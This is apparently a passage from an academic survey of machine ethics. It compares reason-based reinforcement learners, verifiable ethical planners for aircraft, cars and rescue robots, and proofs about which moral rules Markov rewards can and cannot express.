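In the third row, the agent can start towards the drowning person only by moving "down", the one action that waiting rules out. The agent therefore adds "not both *wait* and *rescue*" to its facts, which gives two stable sets, one for each rule. When it picks *wait*, the shield removes "down" and leaves left, right, up, pulling someone out and standing still. After the correction, the only stable set contains *rescue*.

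The judge only has to say what the agent should have done and why, as people often do, and doesn't have to write down a general ranking. But the agent learns a priority only when it guesses wrong. If it had picked *rescue* in the third row, the judge would have said nothing, and the agent would have had to choose at random again in the next conflict.

Dargasz justifies the random choice with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot choose. But the published procedure draws again at every step. With one unranked rule for each of the two children in the lake, the agent could turn back towards the other child whenever the draw changed. It would do better to keep to its first choice until it had finished the rescue.

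The update can also teach a priority that the judge did not intend. Suppose the judge ranks waiting above rescue, and the agent so far knows only *wait*. Someone is on the bridge and someone else is drowning on the agent's side of the river, so the agent could fulfil both duties. It stays off the bridge but ignores the drowning person. The judge names the duty to rescue, and the agent ranks *rescue* above *wait*, because *wait* was the rule it had acted on. When the two duties later conflict, it pushes the person off the bridge. The judge corrects it again, and the agent adds the opposite ranking.

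The procedure never deletes a ranking, so each rule now outranks the other. Under Horty's definitions, the rules therefore defeat each other and the only stable set is empty, so the agent delivers its package as if nobody were in danger. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent human feedback to future work, but this failure occurs even though the judge is consistent. To prevent it, the update would need to check whether the two duties conflicted before ranking them.

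### What the experiments found

Dargasz divides duties into moral goals, such as rescuing someone, and moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge. If a goal is binding, a neural network trained for that goal takes over from the delivery policy. If only constraints are binding, the delivery policy stays in control and the shield filters its actions.

The agent has three networks. Two of them, for delivery and for rescue, learned by deep Q-learning over 3,000 episodes each in the first test. The third estimates how likely each next action is to push someone off the bridge, and the shield blocks any action with an estimate above 0.8. The agent then received 100 episodes of feedback from a judge, a program that already contained both rules and their ranking.

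The worlds were grids, mostly seven squares by seven. In the first world, anyone who fell into the water drowned after 15 steps, but the agent could not observe this timer. Dargasz compared the agent with a multi-objective learner that used Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method to find the weight for its moral rewards. Each row below covers 1,000 episodes, and both agents delivered the package every time.

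| World | Agent | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drowning after 15 steps | reason-based | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| drowning after 15 steps | multi-objective | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| 10% chance of drowning at each step | reason-based | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| 30% chance of drowning at each step | reason-based | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |
| nine-by-nine grid, three bridges | reason-based | 577 | 568 | 40 |

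The agent learned the two rules and the judge's ranking of them. In the first world, it detected 44 conflicts and pushed 44 people, so it broke the constraint only when the constraint conflicted with a rescue. This is good evidence that the parts of the system work together, but weaker evidence about moral learning, since the agent copied a two-rule theory that someone had already written. Dargasz accepts that a hard-coded judge conflicts with the aim of not needing a finished theory, and wants people to take over the judge's role.

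The multi-objective agent did better in the first world. It learned that there was time to let the person on the bridge move on, so it waited a step, rescued the swimmer and pushed nobody. Its higher number of rescues is weaker evidence that it did better, because it had also learned where people fell in and waited there, while the reason-based agent had often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

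Dargasz regards both habits as overfitting, meaning that the agent had learned accidental features of one simulated world that it could not rely on elsewhere. Putting the rescue first is defensible given that the judge did not know the drowning time. But the tests in random worlds do not show that the ranking is good. Every episode in them began in the dilemma, and a collision pushed the person into the water half the time. If waiting one step was enough to clear the bridge, as in the first world, then with a 10 per cent risk of drowning, waiting would have lost about 76 rescues and prevented about 456 pushes. With a 30 per cent risk, it would have lost about 124 rescues and prevented 450 pushes.

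The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does not apply to the random worlds, so there is no multi-objective result for them. On the larger grid, calculating the method's weight took longer than the two-hour limit. The comparison therefore shows that this method scales badly, but it does not show how a multi-objective learner trained on varied drowning times would have performed.

### Good reasons, wrong actions

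Several failures occurred even though the reason theory was correct. In one test, Dargasz changed where people fell into the water, from the shore to a bridge. Abstract reasons protected the agent's ranking from overfitting, so it still recognised its duty to rescue them, but its rescue network had overfitted and steered it to the old place. It made only 99 rescues in the 396 episodes when someone was in the water. The multi-objective agent made 61 in 791 such episodes.

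Repairing the reason-based agent was easier. It needed only a new rescue network, whereas the multi-objective agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

The shield and the delivery network were harder to separate in a world with two bridges, where a person who never moved blocked the shorter route. A network trained without the shield kept selecting moves onto the blocked bridge, the shield kept stopping them, and it made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. After training with the shield on, it used the other bridge and delivered every time. Neufeld's cautious Pac-Man got stuck in the same way.

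Dargasz then moved the stationary person to the other bridge:

| Networks retrained | Deliveries | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 438 |
| bridge guard only | 586 | 0 |
| bridge guard and delivery | 1,000 | 0 |

The rule against pushing people never changed. In the first row, the agent pushed 438 people because the guard had not learned that stepping onto that bridge was dangerous.

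The judge and the networks also applied the duties differently. The judge required the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the guard blocked only steps that would cause a collision. The judge also required the agent to save whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network went to the nearest swimmer, so after pushing someone in, the agent rescued that person before the one already in the water. The judge sent corrections in these cases, but they had no effect because the agent had already adopted the rule in question. The judge's feedback can correct which duties the agent accepts, but not how it interprets them.

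Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water. A reward for each person rescued would have encouraged the agent to push people in and pull them out again. Even with a faultless moral theory, an agent trained on the wrong reward could endanger people in order to act on that theory.

### Acting for the right reasons

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. The fact that a person is drowning is a reason to attempt a rescue, whether or not the agent has noticed. Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it overall, and externally justified if the reasons there actually are support it overall. If a judge taught the agent to wait on the shore whenever a rescue might get its package wet, the agent would be internally but not externally justified in letting someone drown.

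Dargasz argues that an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it. An agent's actions meet this condition if it has learned sound reasons and always acts on them. On this account, the choice of judge matters a great deal, and Dargasz warns that just following public opinion could commit designers to moral relativism without their noticing. One suggestion is to include ethicists and start with a few widely accepted rules.

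A philosopher might object that an agent can do what a reason supports without doing it for that reason. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because it is good for business. Similarly, when the shield removes "down", the delivery network may choose "left" because that is the next best move for delivering the package, regardless of the person on the bridge. Dargasz concedes that artificial agents lack genuine motives, but she thinks an "enforced" willingness to comply is enough for a suitably adapted notion of trustworthiness.

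A defender can reply that the whole system responds to the reason even though the delivery network does not, since without the label or the rule the system would have stepped onto the bridge. Similarly, a person can act for the right reason even if one region of her brain does not process moral reasons. The reply is stronger for the rescue, because there the label switches control to a network whose task is to get people out of the water.

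This reply seems right when the shield blocks an action the agent would otherwise have taken. It works less well after the delivery network has trained with the shield on. That training made the shield practical, but it also weakened the link between the reason and the action. The network now takes the free bridge out of habit, and if someone deleted the rule against pushing, it would probably keep doing so until further training. The rule explains how the agent acquired the habit, but no longer affects what it does.

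The objection also has practical consequences. An agent whose rescue network was trained with the bad reward could truthfully report that it was in the water because someone was drowning, without explaining why that person was in the water. An inspector would therefore have to examine the network's behavior as well as the rules.

### Two kinds of learning

When designers write the norms, the moral theory is independent of learning because the agent does not learn it. The reason-based agent does learn its theory, but from corrections rather than from the rewards that train its networks. Those rewards do not set the ranking of the rules, so making deliveries worth ten times as much would leave *rescue* above *wait*. Anyone can also read the theory and see which rule has priority.

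The two kinds of learning still affect each other, because the judge can correct only what the agent does. In the first world, conflicts arose in 44 of 1,000 episodes. At that rate, 100 episodes of feedback would include four or five. An agent whose route never takes it near the bridge during an emergency will never learn how to rank the duties, so two agents with the same judge could end up with different theories because they had learned different routes. GenEth avoids this by learning from cases that ethicists choose.

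A designer could have the judge go through a fixed set of situations with every agent. The theory would then depend less on the task policy, but someone would have to think of the important conflicts in advance, which case-by-case feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

Later work keeps the division between the two kinds of learning. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a symbolic moral module that sets limits for a separate decision-making module. A "moral advisor", which may be a human overseer, a committee or another program, gives corrections and the reasons for them, much as the moral judge does.

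### The three tests

Different learners could use the same reason theory, as with Horty's logic in general. Dargasz suggests replacing the bridge guard with other safe reinforcement learning methods, which would leave the rules unchanged. However, the experiments tested only one combination of learners, and each new learner would have to learn its own way to carry out a rescue.

Only some changes to the norms require retraining. Editing the ranking of two familiar duties changes the agent's choice immediately, though changing the ranking through feedback could leave two opposite rankings in place. Adding a moral goal requires a new network, and adding a constraint may require both a new guard and a retrained delivery policy, as in the blocked bridge example.

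The two versions differ on the third test. Baum and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete list of the actions that fulfill each duty in each state, so the verdict does not depend on rewards or a learned policy. Dargasz replaces the list with the networks, so only the action the rescue network selects counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue. Suppose two first steps would serve the rescue equally well, but one collides with the person on the bridge. The complete list includes both, so there is no conflict and the agent takes the harmless one. If the rescue network selects the harmful one, the agent detects a dilemma, prioritizes the rescue and pushes the person unnecessarily.

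One proposed improvement would increase this dependence. Dargasz suggests a further default rule to let the agent consider consequences. The rule would rank not pushing above rescue when waiting still leaves a good enough chance of a successful rescue. The agent would measure that chance by the reward it expects from its own rescue policy. It might then make the better choice at the bridge, but a change in its training could reverse the ranking of its duties.

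## Planning agents whose moral rules can be exchanged

A planner computes its actions from a hand-written model of the world. Because it never trains, a change in training cannot reorder its duties. Planners therefore show what a separate moral component can do without interference from a learner.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

Dennis, Fisher and two colleagues describe such an agent for an unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, and develop it further in a 2016 journal article. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for pilots. The agent uses ethical reasoning only when no such plan applies or the plan has failed. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which marks each one with the ethical concerns it might violate.

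Every concern has a rank in the current phase of flight, with higher numbers for worse violations. The agent compares two plans as follows:

1. Count the concerns that each plan violates at the highest rank. The plan with fewer is more ethical.
2. If the counts are equal, compare the next rank down, and so on.
3. If the counts are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical.

In one example, an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, which the agent tries, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three alternatives:

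| Plan | Concerns it may violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| turn left | the rule to turn right | 2 |
| return to base | avoid hitting aircraft | 4 |
| emergency landing | the 500-foot rule; avoid hitting objects on the ground; avoid hitting aircraft | 2, 3, 4 |

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches the turn, the agent rules out that plan too and compares the remaining two plans. Both violate one concern at rank 4, but landing also violates one at rank 3, so the agent returns to base.

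As with the levels in answer set programming, no number of lesser violations outweighs a greater one. The agent records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. With a single concern about letting people drown, saving one of the two children in the lake ranks the same as saving neither, so the designer has to write a separate concern for each child. The ranking also ignores probability, so a plan with a tiny chance of hitting someone is treated the same as one that almost certainly will.

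### What the model checker proved

Model checking is a way of testing a logical property against every run that a model of a system allows. Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that the plans could succeed or fail in any order. They then checked one property for each concern. With B for "the agent believes", c3 for hitting objects on the ground and c4 for hitting aircraft, one of them is:

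G(B(the chosen plan violates c3) → B(every untried plan violates c3 or c4))

In general, if the chosen plan violates a concern, every remaining plan violates one at least as serious. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These properties are weaker than the ordering rule. Once the left turn has failed, an agent that chose the emergency landing would satisfy all four, because returning to base also violates a concern at rank 4. Dennis and colleagues note that more such properties could establish that the agent always takes the most ethical plan.

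The proof also depends on what the agent believes. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes the result as showing that the agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical one. The proof takes the ranking of ethical concerns as given. In another example, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. Under the ranks given in the text, it turns left. The printed code lists the ranks in reverse, which would send the aircraft straight on. The verified property would still hold, because every other plan would violate a concern that the code ranks as worse.

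Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish whether a program applies its ethical rules correctly from whether those rules are the right ones. To test whether the rules are right, they check scenarios where people know what answer they want. For example, an aircraft should land on a public road only if no empty field is available.

They learned the need for such checks from a smart home that ran a re-implementation of HERA with the principle of double effect. During a fire at night, the home was supposed to switch on the lights and evacuate everyone. The designers had given the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10. Since nobody could leave without seeing the way, the lights counted as a bad effect used as a means to a good one, so the principle ruled out the evacuation. Someone could have approved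 every number in the model without noticing this problem. The designers disagreed about how to fix it, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on.

### A moral principle as a constraint

The aircraft's ethical policy compares plans that the planner has already made. In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, put the moral rules into the search for a policy. Their system has three parts:

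- a decision-making model, here an MDP whose rewards concern only the task;
- an ethical context, which contains the information needed for a moral judgement;
- a moral principle ρ, a function that classifies each policy π as moral or immoral.

The planner then solves one problem:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected reward for the task. The planner looks ahead, so if ρ forbids trespassing, it avoids the one-way lane that trapped the supervised car.

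One of their principles follows Ross's theory of prima facie duties. The ethical context contains a set of duties, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and d(s) the probability of starting in s. The expected total penalty from s is

J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × [Σ φ(δ, s′) + J(s′)],

where the outer sum covers every next state s′ and the inner sum covers the duties neglected there. The policy is moral if Σ d(s) J(s) ≤ τ, meaning that its expected penalty does not exceed the tolerance.

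Suppose that abandoning the child at the lake has a penalty of 10 and breaking the promise has a penalty of 1. Lunch is the only reward, and wading in always works. With a tolerance of 1, the agent must save the child. With a tolerance of 3, it can earn more by choosing at random, which the planner allows. Abandoning the child with probability p gives an expected penalty of 10p + (1 − p), which is 3 when p is 2/9. The best policy within this tolerance therefore leaves the child to drown in two runs out of nine, so a tolerance that seems to excuse only small lapses can also permit an occasional serious one.

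With two children and no lunch, every policy has a penalty of at least 10. If the tolerance is below 10, no policy satisfies the principle, and Svegliato and colleagues call the system unrealizable. The developer therefore learns of the dilemma before the agent faces it. But the planner returns no policy, whereas the aircraft always gets the least bad plan available. Svegliato and colleagues recommend that the developer reconsider the system's moral implications and, if it is safe, change the model or the ethical context.

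### The price of morality on the road

A moral constraint may reduce the agent's reward. Svegliato and colleagues define the "price of morality" as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy and that of the best moral policy.

One experiment measured how much value a simulated car loses by following moral rules as it crosses a city. On each road, pedestrian traffic was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and its reward depended only on journey time. The experiment tested prima facie duties, a principle based on divine command theory, which forbids any chance of entering certain states, and one based on virtue ethics, which permits only actions that a moral exemplar has taken in the same state. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the value of the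 best amoral policy on three journeys.

| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | also no normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
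| Virtue | cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue | cautious and proactive examples | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Two theories have identical prices in the second and sixth rows. The cautious exemplar drives at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest way to drive without entering a forbidden state. The agent therefore drives the same way under either theory, though the justification differs.

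The last row does not fit the published definition. If an action is moral whenever some exemplar has taken it, adding examples cannot rule out any action, so the price could not rise. The proactive examples avoid highways and crowded places, and the experiment presumably required the car to be both cautious and proactive.

The experiment contains no moral dilemma, because the cautious way of driving fulfils both of the car's duties. The first is to drive smoothly, which the car neglects if it goes slowly in light traffic. The second is to drive carefully, which it neglects if it speeds or drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. The car neglects a duty only to save time, and with a tolerance of 9 it did so on the first road.

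Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to give the car a set of moral requirements in two ways, by changing its rewards and by defining prima facie duties. The requirements allowed certain risky choices of speed at most once per trip on average and never allowed speeding in heavy traffic. With duties, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements. With rewards, most policies were too slow or broke the requirements. The work took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards. The sample was small, and a limit on average violations suits duties that include a tolerance for violations, but most of the experts failed to get the rewards right despite knowing MDPs well.

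A follow-up by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, adds ethical frameworks for tasks that require a moral community.

### Breaking off an assigned rescue

Moral rules can also change a plan while the agent is carrying it out. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) gives five agents the same planner and the same kind of task, rescuing a particular victim and bringing them to a safe haven. The agents differ only in their "repair rules", which determine when they depart from the plan.

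The utilitarian agent uses this formula to score a state:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The rules work as follows:

- **Amoral:** follow the plan.
- **Utilitarian:** before a move, consider each waiting victim within five cells. If reaching and loading that victim would raise U, do so first and then rebuild the rest of the plan.
- **Deontic:** if the next move enters a hazard zone and another available move does not, take the other move.
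- **Utilitarian-deontic:** make utilitarian detours, but only those that respect the ban on hazards.
- **Dutiful:** make such a detour only if the agent can still reach the assigned victim in time, and make at most one per mission.

Each agent ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 cells. Victims had to be picked up within 45 time units, and the agent could carry two at once. In one version, each step into a hazard zone cost five extra units of time. In the other, it broke the norm but cost nothing extra, with these results:

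| Agent | Makes detours for others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 100% |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 63.3% |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 81.1% |

Suppose the assigned victim is John, and Sheila is five moves away. Picking her up adds 50 to U and the trip subtracts 5, so the detour looks worth 45 points. It may also make the agent too late to save John, which would subtract 100. But the agent scores the state right after it picks up Sheila, and John usually dies later than that, so his death is not counted.

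Looking further ahead would solve only part of the problem. The formula has no term for the assigned victim, so John's death and Sheila's count the same, and the agent would still swap John for someone easier to reach. The promise to John exists only in the original task list, which the repair rules can rewrite.

Adding a prohibition on entering hazards makes the agent less likely to rescue John. The prohibition does not stop the agent from abandoning him, and it adds hazard avoidance to detours as a second cause of failure. If the two caused failures independently, the combined utilitarian-deontic agent would rescue him in about 0.633 × 0.811, or 51 per cent, of scenarios, almost exactly the reported figure. The dutiful agent does better because its rule refers directly to the assigned rescue. It also rescued more people overall, 1.54 per scenario against 1.36 for the combined agent.

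The dutiful agent still lost the assigned victim in about 19 per cent of scenarios. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so in most of these cases the victim was probably inside one. That would be a moral dilemma in the strict sense, because the agent had undertaken to fetch someone from a place it was forbidden to enter. The agents do not represent this as a conflict. They follow the prohibition and let the victim die, even in the version where entering a hazard zone takes no extra time.

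In the version where hazards cost time, the amoral agent's success fell to 72.6 per cent, below the deontic agent's 81.3 and the dutiful agent's 81.2. Those two agents did better because they avoided slow ground, but from that version alone, obeying the norm itself would have seemed to help with rescues.

The dutiful rule works well when the promised task is to save a life. But if the task is to meet a friend for lunch and a child is drowning, the dutiful agent does not help, because the rescue would make it miss lunch. The utilitarian-deontic agent, whose rules do not cover promises, saves the child.

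### If the agent has to learn its model

All these results depend on the model being right. Svegliato and colleagues warn that the accuracy of their system's decision-making model and ethical specification limits its compliance in the real world. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that case studies of ethical reasoners tend to establish the facts by very simple methods or take them from an "oracle". The planners for the unmanned aircraft were written by hand for each scenario.

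In later work on a robot that follows Asimov's laws, Dennis, Fisher and others had the model checker try every combination of labels that the robot could receive about two or three candidate tasks. The proof therefore holds even if a neural network supplies the labels, but it guarantees only that the robot chooses properly given the labels, not that they are true. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) argues for including uncertainty about the environment by using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely an outcome is.

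A rule that requires a forbidden state to have zero probability is much harder to transfer. Suppose a car has driven a road 100 times without entering such a state. If its model uses the observed frequency as the probability, the estimate is 0 and the road is acceptable. But if the true risk were 3 per cent per trip, the car would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of 100 clean trips. If the model instead gives every unseen outcome a small probability, there may be no policy that satisfies the rule, which makes the system unrealizable.

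A tolerance for expected penalties is less brittle, but the planner tends to use all of it. In the user study, every policy based on duties had exactly one violation on average, the most that the requirements allowed. If such a policy takes its risks in heavy traffic, and heavy traffic is more common than the model predicts, the car will exceed its limit. The model's errors will not cancel out either, because a planner looking for fast routes tends to favour those whose risks the model underestimates. A designer can leave a margin by setting a lower tolerance, but on the first journey, lowering it from 9 to 3 roughly doubles the loss in performance, from 7.91 to 16.07 per cent.

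The dutiful agent has the distances and the deadline, so it can calculate whether it will still reach John in time. An agent with learned travel times would have only a probability of reaching him in time, and someone would have to make a moral decision about how much extra risk to John is acceptable for Sheila's sake.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving executive decisions to symbolic components, so that engineers can verify them. Dennis and Fisher also consider agents that learn their users' values but store them as explicit rules. Such an agent could check itself against standard scenarios after each change and report any value that seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) extends ethical verification to all of an AI's development.

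### The three tests

None of these experiments used a learner, so they can show only what a learner would have to provide. Any planner or learner that can list the concerns each plan violates could use the aircraft's ranking. The principle ρ can in theory evaluate a policy from any source, but calculating the policy's expected penalty requires transition probabilities, which many reinforcement learners never estimate. The repair rules rewrite an explicit list of upcoming tasks, which a trained policy does not have. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues add that each new domain would need its own repair rules.

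These agents are not trained, so designers can change their norms without retraining. A new ranking for the aircraft or a new repair rule takes effect at the next decision, but a new principle for the car requires the planner to solve the whole problem again. The verification should also be repeated, which for the intruder example would take less than two minutes.

The aircraft passes the third test because its ranking does not depend on any reward or learned policy. In the work of Svegliato and colleagues, the boundary between moral and immoral policies is also independent of both, but the reward determines which moral policy the car follows and therefore where it uses up its tolerance. The utilitarian rescue agents partly fail the test because the formula that determines whom they save also penalizes time. A designer who raised that penalty to make missions faster would also change the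 agents' ethics.

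## Whether rewards can express conflicting obligations

The designer of a planner can write a moral rule in almost any form, but a reinforcement learner usually gets its instructions as rewards. If rewards cannot express some moral views, the learning method limits the morality an agent can have. Iason Gabriel made a claim of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that technical and normative choices are interrelated, and rejected the view that engineers can work out how to load values into a machine before others decide which values to load. He thought some methods suit some moral theories better than others. For example, an agent that maximises reward resembles the ideal agent of a simple utilitarianism, but it is less clear how rewards could express rights.

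### Uncertainty without conflict

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) were more optimistic in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. They argued that reinforcement learning is general enough to describe an ideal ethical agent. One of their two test cases is a version of "cake or death" in which the agent does not know whether cake or death is ethical.

They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see directly which state it is in. In the state *cake*, baking is ethical and earns 1. In the state *death*, killing three people is ethical and earns 3. The agent can bake, kill, or ask a companion which action is ethical. Suppose that the two states are equally likely, that the wrong action earns nothing and that asking is free:

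| Policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| bake at once | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| kill at once | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| ask, then do what is ethical | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

The best policy is to ask, which seems sensible. But if the companion were away, the agent would kill, because 1.5 is more than 0.5. It would also kill without asking if each step of delay reduced a reward by more than a quarter, since asking would then be worth less than 1.5.

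This is not a moral dilemma, because exactly one action is right in each state. More information removes the difficulty, as it does with the shape in the lake that might be a child or a buoy.

The example also assumes that the rewards of rival moral views share a scale. If baking earned 10 instead of 1, baking at once would be worth 5, more than killing at once. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes how to add up the rewards of several moral theories, weighting each by the agent's degree of belief in it. This is straightforward with a shared scale, but it is often unclear how to construct one.

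Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that if the rewards define morality, then killing three people really is the best action in the state *death*. A defender could say that this state only represents something the agent mistakenly considers possible, in which case an honest companion would never tell it to kill. Knoks and Slavkovik do approve of a reward function that represents only morality, because it gives moral terms something to refer to. They contrast it with the one in Noothigattu and colleagues' study, where Pac-Man learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it learned mixed game points with moral penalties, so nobody could use them to judge whether an action was morally right.

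### Which moral terms fit a reward

Knoks and Slavkovik sort moral terms into families and ask which parts of a reinforcement learner each family can describe:

| | right, wrong, required | good, bad, better | fitting, justified | a reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an action in a state | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a reward | no | yes | no | yes |

Given a moral reward function, an action is right if it belongs to an optimal policy. An action can therefore receive a negative reward and still be right, if it leads to something better later. The reward itself cannot represent whether an action is right or wrong, because rewards come in degrees and rightness does not. At most, it measures how good the action is or how strong the reason for it is.

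There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but a single reward function can represent only one respect in which an action is good. Rescuing the drowning child is good because it saves a life and bad because it breaks a promise. If the designer gives the rescue a reward of 5, this could mean 5 for the child's life, or 6 for the child's life minus 1 for the promise. The agent receives the same number in both cases, and although the designer may have written down the calculation, the agent does not learn from it.

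Knoks and Slavkovik add that reasons come in different kinds, whereas numbers can always be added up. They consider the problem less serious for policies, since a policy collects many rewards and each can count as a separate reason. But an agent that chooses only by the total doesn't use the separate reasons after adding them up.

### A rule that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that a designer cannot always find a Markov reward that expresses the intended task. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The result holds for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

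Suppose a robot serves cake to two guests, one after the other, and can give each a large portion (a) or a small one (b). The host only wants the robot to treat them equally. The robot's state records which guest it is serving but not what it gave the first guest. Two policies are acceptable, *aa* and *bb*, and two are not, *ab* and *ba*. If r₁ is the reward for serving the first guest and r₂ the reward for serving the second, the values of the policies are:

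- V(aa) = r₁(a) + r₂(a)
- V(bb) = r₁(b) + r₂(b)
- V(ab) = r₁(a) + r₂(b)
- V(ba) = r₁(b) + r₂(a)

Each of the four rewards appears once in the first two lines and once in the last two, so

V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

If both equal policies were better than both unequal ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the host's rule. Discounting the second reward makes no difference, because it changes both sides by the same amount. Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the agent must take each action in exactly one state, and report that changing the transition probabilities does not help either.

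The designer could still reward the robot with 1 for every large portion, which makes *aa* the best policy, with a value of 2. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a suitable reward can make any single policy optimal if the policy is not random and depends only on the current state. This may be enough for a designer who needs just one acceptable policy. But *bb* is now worth 0, less than either unequal policy. If there is too little cake for two large portions, the robot will give one guest a large portion and the other a small one.

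Methods that infer rewards from people's choices have the same limit, since most fit a single Markov reward. They would infer that a host who cares only about equal portions prefers large portions, prefers small ones, or has no preference.

Such cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In almost every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment. In addition, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

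### Several duties in one total

Skalse and Abate asked when one reward can replace several. Suppose a designer has k reward functions, such as one for each duty, and a rule that ranks policies by how much of each reward they can expect. They proved that if any Markov reward produces the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the k rewards does:

R = w₁R₁ + ... + wₖRₖ.

A rule that ranks policies in any other way has no equivalent reward. The case of the two children shows what this excludes. Suppose the designer thinks the agent should give the best possible chance to whichever child has the worse chance. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rewards for saving the near child and the far child:

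| Policy | Near child's chance | Far child's chance | Lower chance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| save the near child | 1 | 0 | 0 | w₁ |
| save the far child | 0 | 1 | 0 | w₂ |
| toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (w₁ + w₂)/2 |

The coin toss is best under the designer's rule. But its expected reward is halfway between those of the other two policies, so it can never be higher than both. With equal weights, all three policies tie. A fair lottery can therefore be one of the policies that maximize expected reward, but never the only one.

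Rewards also cannot express strict priority in general. Suppose rescuing the child has strict priority over apologising to the friend afterwards, and the rewards are 999 and 1. One policy always rescues the child and never apologises, which earns 999. Another rescues the child and apologises in 1,999 runs out of 2,000 but leaves the child to drown in the other, which earns 1,000 × 1,999/2,000 = 999.5 on average. The second policy earns more, although strict priority ranks it lower. If the reward for the rescue is larger, the same problem arises at a smaller risk to the child.

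This is consistent with the work on ordered restraining bolts, which finds penalties that enforce a ranking of norms, because those penalties only have to make the right policy best in one environment. In this example, the best policy is always to rescue the child and apologise, and the rewards of 999 and 1 already favour it. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including random ones, because learners in complex environments often fail to find the best policy. If only non-random policies counted, a large enough weight would reproduce strict priority in any finite environment.

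They compare their theorem to one the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If each member of a group maximises expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This supports Gabriel, because a designer who combines several goals in one reward has to add them up, much as a utilitarian adds up people's welfare. But the resemblance is limited, because the designer can reward the agent for keeping promises even when this makes nobody better off.

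Skalse and Abate also prove two results about other kinds of task, one of which concerns caution. Many people would prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. The usual way to describe such a preference is to transform the total reward so that large gains count for proportionally less. Unless future rewards are discounted very steeply, no new Markov reward can reproduce this transformation for every possible sequence of events.

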